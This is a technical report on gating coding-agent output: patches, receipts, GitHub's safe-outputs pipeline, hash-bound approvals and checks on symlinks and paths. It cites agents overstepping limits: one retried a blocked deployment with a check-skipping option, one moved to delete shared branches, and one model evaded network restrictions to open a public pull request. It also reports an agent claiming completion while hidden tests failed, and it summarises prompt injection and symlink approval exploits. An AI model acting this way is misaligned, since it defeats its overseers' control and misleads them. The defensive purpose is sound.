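# Reviewing Code from AI Agents Before It Leaves the Sandbox: Patches, Reports and Execution Receipts

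## Why an agent's code is exported for review instead of written directly

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a programming task. A team can let the agent write directly to its repository, which stores a program's source files and their earlier versions, with the rights of the developer who started the agent. Alternatively, the agent can work on an isolated copy and export a patch, a text file that describes the change. In this setup, only a separate program called the applier can write to the repository, and it applies the patch only after the patch passes automatic checks and a person approves it. The checks and the person's decision form an output gate.

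Exporting an agent's code for review resembles ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the main version, but with less trust in the author. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how the company secures its agent workflows, starts from the position that nobody should trust an agent by default, especially one that reads text from strangers.

### The agent, the harness and the sandbox

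A language model on its own only produces text. To show how text turns into action, Valente built a small agent called Ark, described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). Its central loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a history of recent steps. The model replies with one request, such as reading a file or running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the history and starts the next pass. The loop ends when the model chooses "finish" and supplies a patch, or when the program reaches its pass limit. Commercial agents offer more tools than Ark's five (OpenAI's Codex CLI has more than twenty), but Valente found the same kind of loop in Codex CLI and in the open-source agent OpenCode.

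*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the layer of software around a model that gives it tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback. For review, it helps to separate the sandbox from the rest of the harness. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands cannot reach the host machine, its credentials or the real repository. The rest of the harness passes commands in and reads results out.

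Some systems run the harness inside the sandbox as well. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers using the company's toolkit, says this is convenient for prototypes but recommends keeping the harness outside, so that approvals, audit logs and login details stay on trusted machines. Reviewers have a further reason to prefer this, because a command that runs on the same machine as the program logging it may be able to alter the log.

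### How to read a patch

Ark's instructions to the model include a complete patch in five lines:

```
--- a/file.py
+++ b/file.py
@@ -1 +1 @@
-old_name
+new_name
```

The first two lines are the file header, which names the file before and after the change. The `a/` and `b/` are conventional prefixes, not folders. The third line starts a hunk, which is a continuous block of changes, and shows that it begins at line 1 in both versions. A minus sign marks a line the patch removes and a plus sign marks a line it adds, so replacing a line takes one of each. Longer hunks usually include some unchanged lines around the edit, which help the program applying the patch find the right place.

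Git, the version-control program that most such systems use, adds header lines above these lines. Its patches start each file's changes with `diff --git a/file1 b/file2`, where the two names match unless the patch renames or copies the file. Git's documentation lists extra header lines for changes that plus and minus signs cannot express, such as deleting a file, renaming it or changing its mode (its type and permissions). A reader who skips to the changed lines will miss this information.

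Models get the patch format wrong often enough that Ark repairs it. A typical error is a hunk header with a line count of four above a block of three lines. Git rejects such a patch even when the edit itself is right. Ark recounts the lines and then runs `git apply --check`, which checks whether the patch would apply but doesn't change any files. Because the repair changes the patch the model wrote, a reviewer should see the repaired version.

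The five lines also don't identify the version of the repository they refer to, which a reviewer needs to know. A commit is a saved version of the whole repository with its own identifier, and the base commit is the one the agent started from. Git can record the base commit in the patch file, using an option Ye describes in *format-patch* that adds a line beginning `base-commit:`. Without that information, a patch may still apply cleanly to a later version on which nobody has tested it.

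### A migration from staging to deletion

OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* is a worked example, with code, of an agent that exports its changes. The agent moves two small services from an older programming interface for calling OpenAI's models to the newer one. Each service has its own task, sandbox and patch, because one large change would be hard to review and risky to merge.

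For each task, the host (the trusted machine that runs the harness) creates a fresh sandbox and copies into it one repository and a file of instructions for the agent. The API keys stay on the host. The agent can run shell commands and edit files in the sandbox. It first runs the existing tests on the untouched code, so that new failures aren't mistaken for existing ones. Then it edits the application and its tests, checks that everything compiles, and runs the tests again. Because the agent has edited some of the tests, a pass in the second run is weaker evidence than one in the first. When the agent finishes, the host saves four files in a folder of its own, deletes the sandbox, and moves to the next service.

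A fresh sandbox matters because the agent starts with the files the host meant to supply. OpenAI's toolkit also lets a run resume an earlier session or start from a saved snapshot. In those cases, the host's file list no longer describes what the agent found, so reviewers have to guess the base commit unless someone records it.

Of the four files, only `migration.patch` can change the repository. `migration_report.md` is the agent's prose account of the work for the person who will decide whether to accept it. `migration_result.json` records the outcome in fixed fields, so a program can read it and reject a result with missing or malformed parts. `migration_audit.jsonl` is the execution log, which the host writes line by line during the run, although OpenAI's published loop records only event names. Who writes each file affects how far a reviewer can trust it, because the report and the result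 contain the agent's claims about the run, while the log comes from a program the agent does not control.

OpenAI supplies an optional script that checks the patch, the result and the log, and fails if any task did not produce what it should. OpenAI recommends running such checks on the host before anyone sees or applies a patch, and returning the patch for review rather than applying it automatically. Its example does not include a component that applies the patch.

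OpenAI's walkthrough also ends without a receipt in the strict sense. In this report, a receipt is a short record that uses a cryptographic hash to tie one patch to its base commit, the commands run and their results, though people who build agent tools use the word for almost any record that a run leaves behind. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents and that changes if a single character does. OpenAI's four files are in one folder, but nothing in the walkthrough would reveal that someone had swapped the patch for another after the tests. The patch, report, execution log and receipt together make up the export bundle, which is everything that leaves the sandbox for review.

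### Where a person can still say no

A person can control an agent while it works, when it hands out its result, or after the result is in use.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, started by having users approve its actions as it worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes default settings under which every file write and shell command waits for approval. This lets the user prevent more than any other arrangement does, because they can stop a deletion or an upload before it happens, even one that would leave no trace in a patch. But the user can't start a large task and leave it to run unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts, a sign of fatigue. The company's own experiment supported this interpretation, as paid testers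 caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The same source reports, more encouragingly, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People apparently do read proposals that arrive complete and infrequently. An exported patch is more like a plan than a single command, but it is longer than most plans and arrives after the work is done, so we can't assume users would reject patches at the same rate.

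Anthropic has since moved most command approvals to a classifier, a second model that checks each action before it runs. But edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

When code is reviewed at export, a person makes one decision per task and can refuse the change before it affects the repository, colleagues or customers. This review can't prevent anything the agent did during the run, so the sandbox must have made those actions harmless. Reading a patch also takes longer than clicking a prompt, and finished work waits until someone has read it. The reviewer has test results only if testing comes before approval. Ark requires its user to approve the patch before it applies the change to its temporary copy and tests it, so the user decides without test results.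 OpenAI's agent tests first and includes the results with the patch. GitHub's workflows likewise hold back an agent's writes until the agent has exited and a series of checks has run.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, argues for reviewing even later. His team at OpenAI, which started with three engineers, built an internal product in five months with no hand-written code. The work came to about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposals to merge a change). Human review is optional, other agents do nearly all the reviewing, and few checks can block a merge. Where agents produce far more than people can read, he argues, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." People are almost never interrupted before a merge, but they can then only prevent further damage from a fault already in use. The team also spent some of the saved attention later, cleaning up poor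 code every Friday until it automated much of that work.

Lopopolo adds that the approach would be irresponsible at low throughput and that its success depends heavily on how his team built its repository. The approach also requires that the correction undo the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that opened a public pull request against its instructions. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. A published password or customer record would be just as hard to retract.

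Exporting code for review is therefore the better default for code that matters, provided that the sandbox can contain the run. A sandbox restricts the agent more reliably than prompts that ask a person to approve each command, because people tire of answering them. Reviewers can then focus on whether anyone wants the change, which isolation cannot determine.

### Three kinds of fault

The most ordinary problem a gate must catch is an agent's honest mistake. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks, with some tests that the agent could see and others that it could not, and Ark failed two. In one, it made a shop program reject invalid orders, but an order whose customer had no identifier still produced the wrong kind of error. In the other, it renamed a function but left part of the program dependent on the old name. Both patches passed every visible test. Ten tasks, each run once with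 a small model, are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a change can be broken even when the agent truthfully reports that its tests passed.

An agent's change may also carry out an attacker's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as a web page or an issue in the repository's bug tracker, and the model follows that text as if it came from the user. The resulting patch can be competent code that serves a purpose the user never had. The success rate of these attacks varies widely between models. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against mid-2026 systems. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic sells one of the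 products compared, and the scenarios aimed at data theft, fraud and phishing, not code changes, so the results show that the problem persists, but not how often it would reach a patch.

The remaining fault is action beyond the task. The agent understands the goal and has no other aim, but takes steps that the user would not have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. In another, a check stopped an agent's deployment command, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In a patch, such overreach would appear as edits to files that the user never mentioned, or as a test that no longer runs. These edits are hard to spot because each looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52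 real cases of overreach.

Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not see this in practice. A review gate does not need a separate category for it, because a reviewer sees only the change and should refuse an edit that nobody requested, whatever its cause.

### The reviewed exit must be the only exit

An output gate covers only what leaves the sandbox through the reviewed exit. The pull request that OpenAI had to close bypassed that exit. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it got around the sandbox's network restrictions to reach GitHub, so no reviewer received the change or had a chance to refuse it.

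Even without an escape of this sort, an agent may be able to get past a gate through an exit that the people who set up the sandbox opened themselves, such as an unrestricted network connection, a shared storage folder that the agent can write to, or a credential with write access to the repository. Tools that run on the host are easy to overlook, since the agent calls them from its loop but they act outside the sandbox. The optional host tool in the migration example only fetches documentation, but one that could post comments or open pull requests would give the agent a second way out, using the host's credentials.

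## Setting up the export and deciding who may apply a patch

The basic design rule for an output gate is that the process that produces a change never has permission to apply it. An agent that can push to the repository can bypass the gate by mistake or by following instructions in text it has read. Without that permission, the worst it can do through the reviewed exit is submit a bad patch.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, states the rule in a form that a program can check (MCP is a common format for connecting models to tools). The agent must not hold any write permission at any time while it runs. A script reads the workflow's configuration and reports a violation if the agent's job declares a write permission. This check covers the access token that GitHub issues to the job, but not a personal token left in an environment variable. For such leaks,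 GitHub prescribes a manual audit of every channel through which a credential could reach the agent.

The applier should also hold only the permissions its task requires, so a job that opens issues should not be able to open pull requests. It should work in a clean checkout, never in a folder that the agent could write to, because a repository's Git settings can name programs for Git to run. One threat GitHub lists is that an agent could prepare such a folder and leave it for a process that holds a token.

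### From the agent's job to a draft pull request

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a coding agent as an automated job on GitHub Actions, the company's service for such jobs. The repository owner writes a text file with settings at the top and the task in English below, and GitHub's compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow.

In GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent's job comes first and runs in a container with a read-only token, and a proxy limits its network traffic to listed domains. The agent edits files and makes commits in its own checkout. To request a pull request, it calls a tool named `create_pull_request`. A small server in a separate container checks that the request has the right fields, appends it to a file and replies "success". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, this reply confirms only that the server has recorded the request. An agent may therefore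 mistakenly report that it opened a pull request when it only asked for one.

When the agent finishes, its job exports all commits made since the original checkout and uploads them, along with the request file, to GitHub's artifact storage. GitHub forbids passing requests through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because artifact storage controls access, keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident.

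A separate job without write permission then uses a model to search the stored files for threats. A job with write permission starts only after that search finishes. For each request, it checks the fields, the number of requests, the text, the links, the target repository and any references to other requests, in that order. It does not carry out a request that fails any check.

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the write job checks out the target repository, fetches the latest state of the base branch (the branch the change is meant to join) and applies the agent's commits to a new branch with `git am --3way`. `git am` turns patch files back into commits. If a patch no longer fits the current files, `--3way` lets Git try to merge the changes by comparing the version of each file the agent started from, the agent's version and the current one. Git keeps edits that only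 one side made and reports a conflict where both sides changed the same lines. The job then pushes the new branch and opens a pull request.

The pull request is a draft by default, and GitHub will not merge a draft until someone marks it as ready. The repository's owner controls this setting, and the agent cannot override it.

These steps use patch files, which are no longer the default. GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* lists the default transport as a git bundle, a single file of packed commits, and offers patches as an option called `am`. The choice of transport doesn't change which job may write.

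None of this guarantees that a person reads the change. GitHub offers automatic merging, which is off by default, and an experimental output that merges pull requests once they pass policy checks. An owner who turns these on still keeps the producer separate from the applier, but no person decides whether to merge the change unless the branch's rules require an approval.

### Limits, refusals and missing tests

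By default, a run may open one pull request, which may change at most 100 files. GitHub's page on pull requests gives the maximum patch size as 1,024 KB, but its settings reference gives 4,096 KB. The reference is more likely to match the current software because GitHub generates it from the schema that validates the settings. The two pages also differ on what happens when a patch changes protected files. In one, the job refuses the patch, while in the other it opens the pull request and asks for changes. Operators should set the values they want in the configuration rather than rely on either page.

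At 40 characters per line, 4,096 KB is about 100,000 lines. A limit of that size protects machines from overload, but a team that expects someone to read every line needs a much lower one.

The pipeline fails closed on most errors, meaning the job refuses the change when a check fails or gives an unclear result. If a run requests more pull requests than the limit allows, GitHub rejects the whole batch. If the configuration sets the protected-file policy at run time and the value is unrecognised, GitHub applies the strictest policy. An unrecognised transport format stops the job before it runs any Git command. If a push fails, the job cancels the remaining outputs that do not push code, such as comments, but GitHub does not undo requests that have already succeeded.

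It is less clear what happens when the threat scan hits an error. GitHub states in its security overview that the scan must finish with a "safe" verdict before any write job starts. But in its settings reference, GitHub counts a scan error as a "caution", which blocks automatic merging and requires an independent review. This suggests the pull request can still open. An operator can check by deliberately causing a scan error.

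The difference matters most in a public repository, where even a draft pull request publishes the patch before anyone has read it. If GitHub cannot open the pull request, the job by default opens an issue containing the patch, which also publishes it. Any check for confidential material therefore has to finish before the write job starts.

Pull requests from these workflows also do not start a repository's automated tests by default, because a push made with the standard job token does not trigger other workflows. To start the tests, the owner has to supply another token, which the write job uses to push an empty commit after it opens the pull request. The default keeps the agent's code out of the repository's test environment, where other credentials may be within reach, until someone chooses to run it. But a reviewer may see no failed tests and not realise that none have run. A gate should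 treat a missing result as a failure, for example by making the tests a required check for merging.

### Patch, bundle, branch or shared folder

| Means of export | What leaves the sandbox | Where the base commit appears | When files outside the sandbox change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch file | The changed lines, as text | Only where someone records it | When the applier runs |
| Git bundle | Commits, packed in one file | In the bundle's list of commits it builds on | When the applier unpacks and merges the commits |
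| Branch | Commits, pushed to a server | In the history of the commits | At the push, with the main branch changing only at the merge |
| Shared folder, read-write | Nothing, because both sides use the same files | Nowhere, unless someone records it | Whenever the agent saves a file |

A patch file is the easiest export to check because the reviewer reads the same text that the applier uses. A bundle carries more history. According to GitHub, it preserves merge commits, the author of each commit and content that exists only in the resolution of a merge. But nobody can read a bundle directly, so the gate has to unpack it in a scratch repository and have Git compute the differences.

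Reviewers should check each commit in a bundle or series of patches, as well as the combined diff. If one commit adds a password and the next removes it, the password doesn't appear in the combined diff but stays in the repository's history. Combining the commits into one before export avoids this.

A branch suits teams that already work with pull requests, but pushing it requires write permission. If the agent pushes the branch itself, the producer can write to the repository, even if only to certain branches, and the push may immediately start automated jobs. In GitHub's pipeline, the write job pushes the branch and by default adds a random suffix to the name the agent chose, so that it does not collide with an existing branch.

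The exported change should match the one the agent tested, whatever its format. GitHub lets owners exclude files from the patch, such as generated files or lock files, which record the exact versions of a program's dependencies. The agent runs its tests with those files in place, so the patch may behave differently without them. The excluded files also skip the file checks, but they do not reach the repository.

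Unlike the other three, a shared folder gives the sandbox read and write access to the real project folder on the host. This is convenient on a developer's own machine because finished work appears there without an export step. But every time the agent saves a file, it changes the real one. An editor, a backup program or a development server that reloads changed files may pick up the new version before anyone has looked at it. By the time the developer runs `git diff`, the file has already changed, and they can only decide whether to undo it.

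The comparison may also be incomplete. Git leaves out files that the repository is set to ignore, and if the shared folder contains the `.git` directory, the agent can alter the history and settings that the comparison depends on. Claude Code likewise allows edits inside the project folder and leaves review until afterwards.

Even GitHub's system has a mode like this, for agents that break in a strict container. It gives the agent write access to the host's home and temporary folders. That does little harm on a virtual machine that the operator discards after the job, but on a permanent machine the home folder may hold login details and files that run at the next login. It is safer to share the original folder read-only, let the agent work on a copy inside the sandbox and export the change from the copy.

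### What can change between the test and the merge

Even when the export is sound, the code that reaches the main branch may differ from the code that passed the tests. One cause is base drift, in which the main branch changes while the agent works or the reviewer reads. Suppose an agent renames a function and updates every call to it. Meanwhile, a colleague merges a new file that calls the function by its old name. Each change passed its own tests, but nobody tested them together. Git combines them without reporting a conflict because they touch different files, and the program fails when it reaches the new call.

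GitHub's write job fetches the latest base branch before it applies the patch, so it may produce such a combination when it opens the pull request. If the patch merges cleanly, the job opens an ordinary pull request against the current branch. If there are conflicts, it applies the patch to the commit the agent started from and the pull request shows the conflicts. This is in some ways safer than a clean merge, because a person has to look at the conflicts and resolve them. A clean merge needs a fresh test run, which does not start by default.

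The bundle can also change after approval. A second run might overwrite the patch file, or someone with access might replace it, before the applier reads it. The same problem occurs with a pull request when new commits arrive on the branch after approval. GitHub offers an output that adds commits to an existing pull request, so this can happen during an agent's normal work.

The remedy is to freeze the bundle, compute its hash, tie the approval to that hash and to the base commit, and void the approval if either changes. In the following sequence, with shortened and invented identifiers, `9c2a` is the hash of the bundle and `4e1f` is the base commit:

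1. The agent exits. The host copies the bundle to storage that the sandbox cannot reach and computes its hash, `9c2a`.
2. The host applies the patch to a clean checkout of `4e1f`, runs the checks and records the results under both identifiers.
3. The reviewer reads the stored copy and approves bundle `9c2a` on base `4e1f`.
4. The applier computes the hash again from the file it is about to use and looks up the latest commit on the main branch.
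5. If it finds `9c2a` and `4e1f`, it commits the patch on top of `4e1f` and pushes the result without forcing it.
6. If the hash is now `d803`, the applier refuses the bundle and the approval is void. If the main branch has moved to `7b30`, the approval is also void, and the process returns to step 2 with `7b30` as the base.

The hash should cover the whole bundle, including the report, because a reviewer may have relied on the report when approving the patch, and that approval shouldn't carry over if the report changes. The host has to compute the hash, since a program that can alter the patch inside the sandbox can also supply a matching hash. If another commit reaches the main branch between steps 4 and 5, Git refuses the unforced push in step 5, because accepting it would discard that commit.

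On GitHub, a commit's identifier can partly serve this purpose, because it is a hash that depends on the files and all earlier commits. An agent can specify which commit its review covers, and GitHub marks the review as outdated if the branch has since changed. That label does not withdraw an approval, so the repository also needs a rule that dismisses stale approvals and another that requires a branch to be up to date before it merges. The identifier must come from the pull request, not the sandbox, because GitHub by default recreates the agent's commits to sign them, which gives them new identifiers. If the write job pushes an empty commit to start the tests, reviewers should wait for that commit before approving, because it would make an earlier approval outdated.

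In a busy repository, the main branch may move many times a day, and strict binding would send the same patch back repeatedly. The reviewer needs the new test results and a list of changes to the base each time, but does not have to reread a patch whose hash is unchanged. A team can also queue approved patches and test each one on top of those ahead of it.

### Written rules and enforced boundaries

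A team could try to avoid this work by telling the agent what not to do. Many coding agents read an instruction file at the top of the repository, often called `AGENTS.md`, where a team can write "never push to the main branch". In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced boundary, and published his hypotheses and analysis code before the first run.

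Dhuri gave four agents programming tasks in small web applications that he had built, with tests the agents could not see. Claude Code worked through 20 repositories, while Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) had 12 in common. The agents worked under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length. He turned off the agents' own permission prompts.

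In separate runs, every agent except Gemini CLI also faced four kinds of temptation. In the first, a service refused a request, but its documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In the second, the agent's credential had stopped working, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file beside instructions for a destructive command. The third was a planted instruction to send an access token to a particular address, and the fourth was a recommendation to install an invented package. In all but the package case, a filter between the agent and a mock service enforced the boundary. It contained no model and blocked and logged any request on a fixed list.

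Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 runs behind the filter, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the filter blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in seven of 45 runs with the neutral file and no filter, although the service itself refused three of them.

These figures do not show how well the rules file works on its own. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and those with no file were tested on the three network boundaries only with the filter in place, so he could not measure how often either group would have crossed them without it. The counts of three and two attempts are also too small to show a difference. The package test had no filter, but it showed no difference either, because none of its 30 runs with the rules file or with no file added the invented package.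 One result hints that the file had some effect. In one test, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file, but with the file it tried only once, and the filter blocked the attempt.

However, the agents passed fewer hidden tests with the file (90.9%) than without it (98.2%). Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file's instructions were to do exactly what each task asked, but also to require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request, wherever a caller might retry. Codex CLI added this requirement to parts of the program where the task had not mentioned it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete and its own tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden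 tests did. Dhuri considers its reading of the file defensible, and the 11 steps come from only four repositories, because later steps inherited the first mistake.

One person designed the tasks and scored the results, and almost every combination of agent, task and condition ran only once, so the study is weak evidence about how often agents break written rules. It is better evidence that agents can read the same rule differently. The filter controlled network requests rather than patches, and it worked because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. But it blocked those requests however the agent had read its instructions. Giving write permission only to the applier likewise stops an agent from applying a patch itself, however it reads its instructions.

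Dhuri's study also had an unplanned boundary failure. His setup left access keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment, and one run printed all of them. No agent used a key other than its own, but the leak shows why operators need to check what a sandbox contains as well as its configuration.

In real use, a written instruction and a network restriction both failed to prevent the public pull request that OpenAI had to close, and the change bypassed review. Operators therefore need to test the sandbox's other exits as carefully as the gate. They should also compare what appears under the agent's accounts with what the gate has approved, to notice anything that left by another route.

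## Checking where a patch would write: paths, symbolic links and file modes

The applier can write to the real repository, so the gate must check which files a patch would change before anyone judges whether the change is good. The file names in the patch aren't enough to determine this, because a path can lead out of the repository, and an entry that looks like a text file may be a symbolic link (symlink), which redirects reads and writes to another path. A program should make these checks, since a reader can easily miss the few characters that each one depends on.

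### What Git records about each entry

Git stores a six-digit mode with every entry in a commit. Four modes matter in a patch:

- `100644` marks an ordinary file.
- `100755` marks an executable file, which the operating system can run as a program.
- `120000` marks a symlink.
- `160000` marks a submodule, which is a pointer to one commit in another repository.

For a symlink, Git stores the path of the target as if it were the contents of a file. A patch that adds a link therefore looks like this:

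```
diff --git a/docs/latest b/docs/latest
new file mode 120000
index 0000000..9e8d7c6
--- /dev/null
+++ b/docs/latest
@@ -0,0 +1 @@
+../../shared/notes.md
\ No newline at end of file
```

The `/dev/null` means the file did not exist before. A reader who starts at the plus sign may think the patch adds a one-line text file, perhaps a note about where to find a document. Only the mode in the second line shows that Git will create a link. The last line is a weaker hint, since link targets normally have no line ending, but some text files lack one too.

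Two other changes are just as easy to misread. A new submodule appears as one added line with the words `Subproject commit` and an identifier, and the patch contains none of the submodule's code. When an ordinary file becomes a link, Git writes two entries for the same path, one that deletes the file and one that creates the link. In a long patch, a reviewer may mistake the deletion for routine cleanup.

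According to Git's manual, `git apply --summary` lists the creations, renames and mode changes in a patch without applying it. This is a quick way to see the modes, but a gate needs a stricter list.

### What to refuse and what to escalate

To escalate an entry is to hold the patch until a person has approved that entry in particular. The following defaults suit most repositories:

| Entry in the patch | Decision | Reason |
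|---|---|---|
| An absolute path, or one containing `..` | Refuse | The path may lead out of the repository |
| A new link with a target outside the repository or inside `.git` | Refuse | Programs that use the link will read or change files that nobody reviewed |
| A file below a link that exists at the base commit | Refuse | The write would land wherever the link points |
| An ordinary file turned into a link | Escalate | Programs that write to the old name will change a different file |
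| Any other new link | Escalate | Few tasks need one |
| An executable bit that the task does not call for | Escalate | The system can now run the file directly |
| A new or changed submodule | Escalate | It brings in code that the patch does not show |
| Two names that some file systems treat as one | Refuse | One file may replace or redirect the other |

Refusing unsafe paths should rarely block honest work. Git tracks a symbolic link as a link, so a valid patch cannot contain a path that runs through one unless the same patch first removes the link, as Git's maintainer Hamano explained in *apply* (2015). Hamano also notes that Git does not produce paths outside the working area unless the user chooses an unusual file name prefix.

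New symbolic links that point outside the repository need a separate check because `git apply` accepts them. Creating a link such as `docs/latest` changes nothing outside the repository, but a build script or code from a second patch can later write to it and change the file it points to. Each patch could look harmless by itself, so the gate has to check the link when it arrives.

Submodules deserve escalation even when the code they point to is sound, because Git has repeatedly had flaws in how it places them on disk. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* describes one flaw, recorded publicly as CVE-2025-48384, in which Git dropped an invisible character from the end of a submodule's path and checked the submodule out in the wrong place. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) describes another submodule flaw,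 fixed in November 2026, in which Git could validate an extremely long path under one name and write it under a shorter one. An attacker could use the difference to run code on the machine of anyone who cloned the repository together with its submodules.

Name collisions are hard to notice because they may not exist on the machine that runs the gate. Linux normally treats `Cache` and `cache` as two names, while Windows and macOS by default treat them as one. macOS can also treat two encodings of the same accented letter as equal. A gate on Linux may therefore approve two files that become one on a developer's laptop. Docker's *CVE-2026-45571* gives an example from go-git, a library version of Git, in which some crafted names affected only Windows users and others only macOS users. A gate should apply the rules of every system on which people check out the repository.

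### Approval prompts that named the wrong file

A symbolic link already in a repository can mislead the person who approves a change. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six coding assistants followed links out of the project folder and wrote to files elsewhere on the developer's machine. Several showed an approval prompt that named the link but not its target. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the change before asking, and Augment did not ask at all. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

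Google, Amazon and Cursor treated the reported behavior as a vulnerability. Google fixed its Antigravity editor on 22 May, Amazon fixed Q Developer on 27 May in version 1.69.0 of its language server, and Cursor released its fix in version 3.0 by 5 June. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but released no fix when Wiz published on 8 July. The Hacker News advised against using either tool on untrusted repositories. Users of these two tools should check the release notes for a later fix before relying on the prompts.

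Anthropic rejected the report about Claude Code as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a company designs a product to resist. It argued that the user had confirmed trust in the folder when starting the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that a prompt naming only the link does not provide it.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a folder of hostile code can harm a developer in many ways that no edit prompt would catch. But a user who trusts a folder has agreed to work with what is inside it. These writes landed outside it, and a user can't take responsibility for changing a file that wasn't named in the prompt.

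Claude Code now resolves links and warns the user before it writes to a sensitive file, but Anthropic and Wiz differ on when it began doing so. Anthropic dates the warning to version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says the protection is present from version 2.1.173. The warning may have existed in February without covering the case Wiz tested.

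When an agent works in a sandbox and exports a patch, a write through a link cannot reach the developer's own files. A change to a target outside the agent's copy of the repository does not appear in the patch, and it disappears when the host deletes the sandbox. The danger returns if a program on the host opens, copies or writes files under names that the agent chose. The gate should also show the reviewer where each new link leads.

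### Why copying the folder is riskier

Copying the agent's finished folder over the real one, or unpacking an agent-made archive of it on the host, lets through more kinds of object than a patch does. A copied folder may include the `.git` directory, with any settings the agent changed, as well as files that Git ignores. It may also contain special files, such as named pipes, that make a program hang when it tries to read them.

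Archives add further risks. Depending on the format, an archive can store absolute paths, paths containing `..`, file owners, permission bits that make a program run with its owner's rights, and hard links, which give a file a second name. Some unpacking programs refuse dangerous entries by default, but others do so only with the right options.

A copying program that follows a symbolic link in the agent's folder may copy the contents of one of the host's files into the export. If a link already exists at the destination, the program may write to the file it points to. Copying a folder over an older version also does not normally remove files that the agent deleted.

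A patch can contain only the few entry types that Git supports. It can't set an owner, create a named pipe or carry special permission bits, and it lists every deletion. If the only export available is a folder, the host can convert it to a patch. On a disposable machine, the host copies the folder's contents, without `.git` and without following links, into an emptied checkout of the base commit. Git then computes the difference, and the gate treats the result like any other patch.

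The report and the execution log still have to leave the sandbox as files. The host should fetch them by fixed names, limit their size and refuse anything that is not a regular file. If it followed a symbolic link named `migration_report.md`, it could copy a private file from the host into the bundle.

### The check, step by step

The checker should run on a disposable machine or container with no credentials and no network connection. It starts from a clean copy of the repository at the base commit.

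1. **List the entries.** Run `git apply --cached`, which applies the patch only to the index, Git's list of files for the next commit, and writes no working files. Then run `git diff --cached --raw --no-renames --ignore-submodules=none -z` to list each path with its old and new mode. If either command fails or crashes, refuse the patch.
2. **Check the modes.** Compare each entry with the table of refusals and escalations. For a link, read the target from Git's stored contents, not through the file system.
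3. **Normalise each path.** Split the path at its slashes and refuse it if any part is empty, `.`, `..` or `.git` in any capitalisation. Also refuse a leading slash, a backslash, a Windows drive letter, control characters or an excessive length. Then make a second spelling for comparison, with all letters in lower case and accented letters in one encoding, and look for collisions among all files and folders in the patched index.
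4. **Resolve the parent folders.** For `a/b/c.txt`, look up `a` and then `a/b` in the patched index, using the comparison spelling. If either is a link, refuse the patch. Resolve the target of each new link in the same way, one part at a time, starting from the folder that contains the link.
5. **Require every result to stay under the repository root.** Compare whole folder names, because `/work/repo-old` begins with the same characters as `/work/repo` but lies outside it.
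6. **Apply the patch in a disposable checkout.** Run `git apply --index` from the root of a second clean copy, as a user with no special rights.
7. **Compare the files with the list.** Walk through the disposable file system without following links. Refuse the patch if a file changed that the list does not name, or if an entry on the list is missing or has the wrong type.

The options in step 1 prevent omissions. Without `--no-renames`, Git may combine two paths into one entry. The `--ignore-submodules=none` option overrides repository settings that can hide submodule changes from a comparison. The `-z` option makes Git print exact names. Without it, Git quotes unusual characters, and a checker that misreads the quoting would examine the wrong path.

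In step 3, the checker should reject a strange path rather than repair it. If it rewrites the path and approves the new version, the applier may still use the original. Git itself had an error of this kind, the November 2026 flaw with overlong paths, and the project fixed it by rejecting such paths.

Step 4 uses the patched index because the state before the patch can give the wrong answer. For example, a patch may legitimately replace a link named `assets` with a folder of the same name. Hamano's check in `git apply` likewise tests paths against the result of the whole patch, so it allows this replacement but catches a patch that creates a link and then places a file beneath it. The index also stores links as plain entries, so looking up a name there cannot follow a link.

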